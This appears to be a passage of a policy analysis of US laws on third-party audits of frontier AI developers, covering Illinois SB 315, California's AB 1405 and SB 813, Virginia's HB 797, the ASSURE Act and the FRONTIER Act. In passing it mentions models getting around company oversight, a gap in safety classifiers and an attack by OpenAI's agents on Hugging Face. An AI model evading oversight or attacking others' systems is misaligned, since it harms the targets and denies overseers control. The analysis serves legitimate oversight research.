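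The European Commission's supervision is the hardest part of the audit system to reproduce. The Commission can demand information from, investigate and fine a platform that ignores its auditor, yet it did not impose its first fines over systemic risk until 2026. The AI Act gives it similar powers over model developers, with lower maximum fines, but no annual audit reports to work from. An American state with an audit mandate would have the reports, but its attorney general might lack the staff to read them and follow up.

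## Illinois: the first enacted annual audit of frontier developers

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement is part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first American law to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Most of the act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which lost their audit clauses before they became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among a few features that Illinois added, along with stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a bar on local AI regulation.

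Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so any judgement of the act has to rest mainly on its text.

### Which developers need an audit

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's enacted SB 53 uses the same figures. The state's abandoned audit clause would have applied from $100 million in revenue.

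The 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If a company slightly fine-tunes an open model that another firm trained with more than 10^26 operations, the result is therefore arguably a frontier model. The revenue test would still exempt a start-up from the audit, but it might not exempt a large bank, since the revenue doesn't have to come from AI. A court would probably resist this reading, because the act defines a developer as someone who trains a model using that much computing power. A draft of 19 May had two sentences about companies that modify other firms' models, but the enacted text omits them.

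### The auditor's qualifications and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to conditions in section 10(d). The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that works with specialist subcontractors could therefore qualify, the kind of pairing Homewood and colleagues recommended. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although no such standards exist specifically for frontier AI safety.

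The act does not define the financial interest it bans auditors from having. It expressly allows fees, so the ban presumably covers things like shares and loans. Unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, the act does not stop auditors from selling the developer other services or limit how many years they can audit the same developer. A firm that had tested a developer's models could go on to audit the developer, which helps while experts are scarce but means the firm could lose more business if it displeased the developer.

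The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act does not mention staff interviews, visits or access to the models. An auditor could argue that system logs and internal emails are necessary materials, but it would be harder to argue that interviews are. A developer that wanted a narrow audit could hand over documents and refuse the rest. The act has no procedure for settling such a dispute, though the auditor could describe the refusal in its report.

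The developer can also impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials, and require the auditor to read them on the company's premises. These limits are reasonable for files that describe, say, how to get past a model's biological safeguards, but if the developer applies them to everything, an auditor without notes or copies would struggle to show how it reached its conclusion.

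The auditor's report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior staff the developer has made responsible and how much power they have;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
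- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The item on methods will probably be the most useful to a sceptical reader, because it should show whether the auditor tested system logs or only read policies. Readers of the EU's platform audits have often found this hard to tell.

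### The standard: substantial compliance with section 10

Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it every year. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

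The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its safeguards, security, internal governance, use of outside assessors and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The act sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer has to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous but can choose the threshold itself.

There is a good argument for this approach. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A test for biological risk written into the act in 2026 might well have been obsolete before the first audit. But under this approach the developer sets the standard for its own audit, so a company that promises less will find it easier to pass. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. An audit strengthens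 that incentive by making breaches easier to discover.

The act also leaves the auditor to decide which breaches count, because it defines neither "substantially" nor "material". An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, would have required a list of "any identified instances of noncompliance". The final wording lets the auditor leave out a breach it considers minor, such as a missed signature. This can keep reports shorter, but two auditors could report the same facts differently.

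The auditor measures compliance only with section 10, so the audit does not cover some of the act's other duties. The auditor does not have to check whether the developer respected the whistleblower protections in section 20 or reported critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as section 15 requires. California allows 15 days for these reports, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor might still come across a late report, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the developer must follow that description.

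### What such an audit could find

If a developer ran a promised biological test two weeks after release, the auditor would have to report the breach only if it considered the delay material. The auditor probably should report it if the framework made the test a condition of release, because the public would have had access to the model for two weeks before anyone knew the result. The auditor could reasonably leave the breach out if the developer had already run an almost identical test on time.

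If the company promised in its framework only to run a short multiple-choice quiz on biology, and ran it on schedule, the auditor would have no deviation to report. The auditor may add that the quiz couldn't detect a dangerous model, but the act does not require that opinion, and the company is unlikely to request it.

Vague promises would also be easy for developers to keep. HB 3506, the state's unsuccessful 2025 bill, would have required the auditor to identify passages too unclear to audit. The lack of such a requirement is probably SB 315's most regrettable omission, since the auditor could have met it without scientific judgement.

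The audit could be more valuable for finding failures that the company has not noticed. Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. If a framework promised that these classifiers covered all traffic, an auditor who sampled system logs might find a gap like that in the first year. An auditor who only read the policy and interviewed its author would probably miss it, because both would describe how the company believed the classifiers worked.

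A developer that loosened its framework to avoid a breach would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor can check whether the developer published both on time, but does not have to judge whether the justification is adequate. Readers could still compare the old and new versions.

The assessment of internal controls is the part of the report closest to a judgement of quality. As under SB 1047, the auditor must examine how much authority senior staff have. A thorough auditor would look for a case where one of them objected to a release and find out what happened next. The audit also covers models a company keeps for its own use, because the framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

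### From engagement to publication

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. If a company with a frontier model first passed $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would qualify at the start of 2029, and the audit duty would apply to it from around the start of April. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have almost no record of compliance to examine, unless it looked at the framework the company already had under California or New York law.

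The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act does not specify when in the year the audit must start or what period it must cover. If a developer signs a contract in December 2028 and the auditor takes six months, the developer would receive the report in June 2029. It would then have 30 days to publish the report, so the public might not see the first audit until July 2029, three years after Pritzker signed the act.

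A longer delay is possible because the 30 days run from "receiving the audit report", and the developer and its auditor could exchange drafts for months before either called one final. The Attorney General could eventually argue that the developer had failed to have an audit performed, which carries a penalty, but the act sets no date after which a late audit counts as a failure to perform one. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids most of this problem by requiring the auditor to finish within a year of the start of the audit period, and Illinois could add a similar deadline in one sentence.

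Within the 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers the act. The developer writes the summary and can choose what to emphasise, but anyone can check it against the redacted report.

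### Redaction and the state's access

The developer also makes the redactions, and can remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

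Officials can ask for access to the full report, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public version. The state already receives that version, so this right adds almost nothing. The draft of 11 May allowed redactions in the officials' copy only where federal law required them. The Illinois General Assembly's second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, removed that limit. California's SB 1047 would have let the state's Attorney General obtain the full report on request.

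Another clause exempts unredacted reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which shows that legislators expected the state to hold them at least occasionally. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain one during a lawsuit. But before suing, the Attorney General would have to decide whether to do so based on a report redacted by the potential defendant. Since the exemption already protects confidentiality, it's hard to see why officials should have to work from the public copy.

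The next year's auditor could partly check the redactions. The redaction rules are in section 10 and the auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, so it could report that the company had cut too much from the previous audit. But that report would come a year late, and the company could have changed auditors in the meantime.

### Penalties

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on how severe it is. The violations include:

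- failing to have an audit performed as section 10(d) requires;
- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a banned false statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

Under the Illinois act, a developer can face a civil penalty for skipping its audit even if no harm occurs. SB 1047 would have imposed a civil penalty for a skipped audit only if this led to harm or imminent danger. An audit by a firm with a financial interest in the developer would probably also violate the Illinois act, because it would not meet the act's audit requirement.

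A bad finding has no automatic effect. The developer doesn't have to follow the recommendations, reply to them or delay a release. But breaching the framework violates the law, so the Attorney General could use the report to outline a case. The penalty clause has no exception for minor breaches, so the state could in theory pursue one the auditor considered immaterial.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A company that feared a damaging report might find it cheaper to skip the audit, at least once, though people would notice the missing report. Private parties cannot sue under the act, and it sets no penalty for auditors, even dishonest ones.

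### Accepting a federal audit instead

Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Illinois act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The agency must designate at least one whose requirements for incident reporting and independent third-party audits are substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter, though the incident reports need not go to Illinois. The federal measure must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The draft of 11 May let federal rules replace only the section on incident reporting, so the Illinois audit would have applied regardless. The amendment of 19 May extended the option to the whole act and added the condition about audits.

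To use this route, a developer declares its intention to the agency. Illinois then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard counts as a violation of the Illinois act. The state could therefore seek its own penalties for a breach of the federal standard. A federal law could still displace the Illinois act entirely, whatever section 17 provides.

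The audit condition doesn't quite match the Illinois audit. The federal audit has to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, while the Illinois auditor does not have to check whether incident reports were on time. A federal audit that copied section 10(d) exactly might therefore fail the condition, though the agency could probably overlook the difference by stressing the word "substantially". For now the question is theoretical. No federal law required such audits when Pritzker signed the act, so the agency cannot yet carry out its duty to designate one.

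### How the bill passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the act's sponsor, had introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), in February 2026. Its synopsis covers frameworks and incident reports but does not mention an audit. On 11 May she filed an amendment to replace the text of SB 315, an older bill, with a version that contained the first draft of the audit clause. The Senate passed the revised bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

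The clause changed a lot in that time. At a hearing on 13 May, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. He was right about that draft, which required only that auditors follow best practices.

| | Version of 11 May | Enacted law |
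|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None | Demonstrated competence, with access to frontier safety experts |
| Conflicts of interest | No rules | No financial interests or result-dependent pay; conflicts disclosed |
| Main finding | Steps taken to comply, and any noncompliance | Whether the developer substantially complied, and material deviations |
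| Limits on the auditor's handling of files | None | Developer may impose security rules |
| Deadline for publishing the report | None | 30 days after receipt |
| Redactions in the state's copy on request | Only where federal law required | Same grounds as the public copy |

According to CNHI, the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. CNHI does not specify who asked for which change, so it is unclear whether Anthropic wanted the limits on the state's access. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

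### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. OpenAI wanted the large states to adopt similar laws that would amount to a national standard. Chris Lehane of OpenAI praised the legislature's "thoughtful framework" in a statement to WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The company had earlier supported another Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Lehane has since called that blanket support an oversight and denied that OpenAI ever favoured the shield. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI laboratory to support SB 315.

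Their support is not very surprising, because both companies already publish frameworks, and Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of its own procedures. The act would make a similar review compulsory for Anthropic and its large competitors. The Illinois clause also avoids Anthropic's main objection to the SB 1047 audit, that auditors might end up judging whether safety measures were good enough.

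The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, NetChoice's testimony to a House committee on 26 May, Bos (2026) argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". After the bill passed, Bos asked Pritzker to veto it, or at least strike section 10(d).

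CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) proposed instead that Illinois first study whether qualified auditors existed and what standards they would apply, as Virginia had decided to do. Virginia's study will also cover whether the state could license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI systems.

NetChoice's criticism is partly right, because AI safety auditing is an immature profession and the act does not explain how its standards will be developed. But the act specifies what the audit must assess and what the report must contain. The May testimony also criticized a ban on models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk, neither of which was in the bill. Such a ban would have made the auditors' job much harder. Under the act, they mostly have to compare a company's conduct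 with its own published promises.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought the trade groups' argument was weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and it expected the law to speed up the growth of auditing expertise. They have somewhat longer, since the first reports are not due until 2029. Whether that is enough time depends on whether someone writes usable standards before then, which the act does not require anyone to do.

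Objections about cost were less convincing. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, but such firms are unlikely to have revenue above $500 million. Kudon's other two objections, reported by CNHI, were better. He said that the revenue threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew, and that an extra duty in Illinois departed from the plan for three states to share one framework.

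Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab welcomed the bill but considered its requirements modest for the scale of the technology, and he worried that low standards might become the long-term norm. This seems a fair concern about the audit, since legislators elsewhere may copy the "substantially complied" wording along with the mandate. Edly-Allen said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the law's purpose was to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. Pritzker would have preferred a federal law, according to the Daily Herald, but said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass one.

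### Preparations for 2027 and 2028

Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty. From that date, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of companies that have filed, so the public should be able to see which ones to expect audit reports from.

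The fees could matter more to the audits than the statements do, because large frontier developers must together cover the cost of administering the act. The agency could therefore hire people to read the reports without asking the legislature for more money. But it has no explicit power to set rules for auditors, which California's agency would have had under SB 1047. Its first annual report on frontier AI is due by 1 January 2029, probably before many audits are public, and does not have to discuss them. The agency can recommend changes to the act in that report, such as a deadline for completing audits.

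By early December 2026, less than a month before developers have to file, the agency had apparently not published a disclosure form, a fee or any guidance on the audits.

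## California's 2026 laws on AI auditors: rules for the profession before a duty to be audited

On 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois required frontier developers to hire auditors, Governor Newsom signed two California laws about AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. SB 813 lets a state agency designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), a mark of expertise in assessing AI risk.

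Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although CBS News' headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and a reference to "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) suggested otherwise. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. AB 1405 has no such disclaimer, but it does not create a duty to be audited either. California's frontier developers therefore still have only the SB 53 duty to describe how they use outside assessors.

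### Why the legislature began with auditors

As of July 2026, no California bill requiring independent audits of AI had become law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators had proposed such requirements for frontier models, automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots. In a letter the committee cited as a possible explanation, four trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and robust rules for auditors' professional conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to hold auditors accountable.

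That is a generous reading of the opposition. When SB 813 proposed part of such a framework, TechNet opposed it and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes the Business Software Alliance, which opposed the registry bill and preferred impact assessments to audits of private companies. Still, the two laws will make it harder to argue against a future mandate on the ground that nobody regulates the auditors.

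### AB 1405: which audits need a registered auditor

The Government Operations Agency, which would have written the audit rules under SB 1047, must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

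If a developer hired a firm to check whether it had followed the framework it published under SB 53, the firm would have to register, because it would be examining controls the developer needs to obey state law. METR probably would not have to register to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, because it would be examining the model rather than the developer's controls. It is less clear whether a firm reviewing Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would have to register, because the policy presumably shares many controls with the company's separate SB 53 framework.

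In 2025 the bill covered only audits required by state statute, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no such requirement existed. The registry might therefore have opened with no audits to cover. The final version also covers audits that companies commission voluntarily.

Read literally, the wider wording would require a developer's internal audit team to register, because the ban applies to any unregistered "person" and the definition of a covered audit does not say the auditor must come from outside the company. Legislators presumably did not intend this, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party". The agency can adopt regulations and could use them to exclude in-house teams.

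Registering is easy. An auditor pays an annual fee and gives the agency its contact details, any certifications, a list of the California laws it audits under, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also submit its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, but the law gives it no explicit power to reject applicants who lack the skills, so an unqualified person could probably register.

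### Independence, employment and the audit report

The neighbor would have more trouble carrying out an audit lawfully, because registered auditors must follow these rules:

- The people on the audit must together have the knowledge and skills it requires.
- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
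- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control or assessment that it designed or ran for the client.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- The auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rule on evaluating one's own work is narrower than the EU's ban on selling other services to an audited platform. A firm that had designed a developer's biological test could not audit whether the developer's testing was sound, but it could do an audit that excluded the test. This seems a sensible compromise while few firms understand frontier models, though the rule would still disqualify the firm from most audits of a whole framework.

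The employment rules are weaker than in the 2025 version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. An auditor can now sign a report and start negotiating for a job with the client the next day. AI developers can offer experts far more interesting and better-paid work than most audit firms can, so the old rule was worth keeping, even though it would have deterred some recruits.

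Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's standards and their reports cover the required subjects. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow two similar sets of rules. However, a firm with little experience of AI can rely on standards written for a different kind of work, although those standards also require competence.

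All auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only where appropriate ones exist. The law therefore does not require auditors to follow standards that nobody has written, which was NetChoice's complaint about Illinois, but it leaves a good deal to their judgement for now.

The audit report must cover the audit's scope and results, ways to fix any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its internal safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including gaps in evidence or access. For example, if a developer refused to let the auditor interview staff and this left a material gap, the report would have to mention it. The Illinois act requires a description of the auditor's methods, but not of what the auditor could not examine.

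Only the client has a right to the report. If a developer ran a promised biological test two weeks after release, a registered auditor reviewing its testing should record the lapse, but the developer could keep the report private. The auditor must retain the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years, so the state or a plaintiff might still obtain them in a lawsuit.

### Misconduct and penalties for auditors

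Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward, and must share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them. This protection matters because an audit firm's staff are probably the people most likely to know that someone softened a finding.

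The agency may investigate a report but does not have to. A violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the agency instead notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers.

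AB 1405 sets no fines. Removal from the register would stop a firm from selling AI audits in California, which could ruin a firm that does only those audits but would hurt a large firm less. The law also sets no penalty for auditors who never register, even though registration is its central requirement. The Attorney General might be able to act against them under California's general law on unfair business practices.

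### SB 813: what an IVO is and what designation permits

By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending or removing them. The law does not set a deadline for the agency to designate any IVOs.

An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates if the fee does not depend on the result. The law rules out "operational or management dependence" on a client. The EU's code of practice uses almost the same phrase for its external evaluators, but also rules out financial dependence.

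The agency must convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards and develop the criteria. Including competitors should make it harder for one company to shape the criteria around its own practices, but it offers less protection against preferences the companies share, such as for undemanding assessors. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, again with no deadline.

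No California law reserves any task for IVOs, and a registered auditor without the designation can do the same audits. An IVO can advertise that the state has recognised its expertise, which may attract clients and reassure their investors or insurers. Losing the designation would presumably damage its reputation. The agency's procedures for removing the designation must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses, among other things.

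Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and describes relevant changes to its governance and funding, but does not have to include findings about any developer. Officials could use the reports to judge the IVOs, though they would learn little from them about whether frontier models are safe.

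### California and Illinois compared

| | California (AB 1405 and SB 813) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Must large frontier developers get an audit? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Does the state register or designate auditors? | Registration compulsory from 2029; IVO designation optional | No |
| Who must receive the audit report? | The audited company | The public and the state, in redacted form |
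| Penalty for a developer that skips an audit | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Consequence for an auditor that breaks the rules | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | No penalty in the act |

Illinois will require audits, but nobody in government will check beforehand whether the auditors are competent. California will keep a list of auditors and be able to remove bad ones, but it relies on companies to order audits voluntarily. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic and G42 have not yet completed even the compliance reviews they promised, so voluntary demand for audits may be low.

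If the legislature had to choose one of these approaches, the Illinois one would probably reveal more about frontier developers, because even a mediocre published audit gives outsiders something to examine, which a good register with no audits does not. The main risk is that a clean report from an incompetent auditor could falsely reassure people.

The two states' laws may complement each other. The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and an IVO could cite its designation as evidence. A firm that audits a Californian company for Illinois would also examine many of the controls the company needs under SB 53, so it might have to register in California. It might be exempt because AB 1405 does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits required under other statutes that took effect earlier, but it is unclear whether that includes statutes from other states.

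Developers will probably have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much guidance from California. The Illinois audit duty begins on the day California's IVO criteria are due, and the registry may not open until a year later.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 was very different when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models acting autonomously. The organizations would have certified models and applications, and revoked the certificates of any that did not meet their requirements.

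If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The plaintiff could still have won by rebutting that presumption with enough evidence of carelessness.

Suppose an attacker uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient sues the developer for negligence. The patient would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. Under the 2025 bill, the certificate would also have counted as proof of care until the patient produced evidence against it. Most of that evidence would have been in the developer's files, so a patient who could not get them might have lost before the case reached a jury.

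The case for the shield was reasonable. Audits cost money and may turn up embarrassing problems, so protection from lawsuits would give developers a valuable reason to get one when they have no duty to. Specialists who examine a model before an accident may judge its safeguards more fairly than a jury that already knows what went wrong. Developers would also have known in advance what they had to do.

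But the shield would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to compete for their business. The Attorney General's approval of each certifier's plan would have limited this but not prevented it. A certificate might also have had little to do with the failure that caused the harm. A developer that was largely safe from lawsuits would also have had less reason to do more than the certifier asked.

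These objections seem stronger than the case for the shield, at least until someone can reliably certify that a frontier model is safe. The shield would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the risks and safeguards the certifier had tested.

It is not clear why McNerney dropped the presumption. A Senate committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 in April 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 23 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). McNerney revived it on 5 January 2026 with amendments that removed the presumption, replaced the certifying bodies with IVOs and gave a new state commission the job of designating them. The legislative summaries do not explain the changes, and the Assembly committee's analysis of July 2026 does not discuss the presumption. McNerney may have given it up to get the bill moving again, but the Appropriations Committee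 could have held the bill back for another reason, such as cost.

The final law has a much weaker provision, which the Assembly committee added in July in response to stakeholders. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The jury can weigh the audit with the other evidence, which a judge would probably have allowed anyway. The provision applies whatever the audit's result, so a developer could mention an audit that had gone badly, but the injured person's lawyers would then want to see the report.

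### The safety standards that also disappeared

In the summer of 2026, SB 813 would still have required the state commission to write two kinds of standards. "Minimum compliance standards" would have helped auditors check whether an AI system met state law. "Advanced safety standards" would have let IVOs judge whether a system went well beyond the law, including whether the measures against its risks were adequate. California would have had official criteria for adequacy assessments, though companies would not have had to use them.

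The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, which favored the plan because a standing commission could keep the standards up to date. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could have enough expertise in fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. TechNet warned that AI companies could face conflicting standards because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar ideas.

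The Chamber's objection was a good one, but it supported a larger staff or specialist committees more than it supported having no standards. In August, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency and its working groups. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day with no votes against. With the standards removed, IVOs propose their own methods and the agency decides whether they are good enough. Two IVOs could assess the same developer by different methods and reach different conclusions, with no official standard for judging which was right.

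### Virginia's HB 797

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent AI auditors, under either an existing agency or a new one. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended. The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave evidence on California's two bills, so its timetable may be optimistic.

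The coalition also describes California's laws as creating a licensing process for IVOs. This overstates what an IVO designation does, because an auditor can work without one. Virginia could go further by making it illegal to audit without a licence and testing applicants' competence before granting one. Like California, Virginia would then regulate auditors before requiring any audits.

### The ASSURE Act

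MLex (2026) called California's two laws "just the first step" towards future auditing requirements. The next step came within three months, when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on 7 December 2026. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, calls the people who would do the checking auditors, while Bauer-Kahan calls them "state-assigned embedded evaluators" in her statement on the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

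The state would assign evaluators to large frontier developers, which the bill defines as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 53 and the Illinois act use revenue instead. A spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue yet, and would leave out a bank that only makes small changes to someone else's model.

Because the state would assign evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one or replace a critical one. An evaluator working inside the company could also notice problems much sooner than an annual auditor. If a developer was about to release a model without a promised biological test, an embedded evaluator might find out in time to object, while an Illinois auditor might report the lapse a year later. But evaluators who work in a company every day can come to see things as its staff do, so the state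 might need to rotate them.

Bauer-Kahan's statement does not specify who would employ or pay the evaluators, whether they would come from the AB 1405 registry, who would read their findings, or whether they would judge whether safeguards are adequate or only check compliance. It also does not mention any power for evaluators to stop a release.

The bill would add other duties and powers:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them.
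- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. SB 53 generally allows 15 days.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

Bauer-Kahan argues that SB 53 leaves the public too dependent on what companies choose to reveal. She cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. This is a strong argument for clearer reporting rules, but it supports embedded evaluators less directly, since a company could report every incident promptly without an outsider on site.

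The Secure AI Project and Encode AI are sponsoring the bill. Both had supported SB 813 on the condition that legislators amend it. AB 1 still has to pass both houses, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto it.

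## The federal FRONTIER Act: a compliance audit and a licensed assessor

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The largest companies would also need an outside assessor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, which no American law yet requires. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties.

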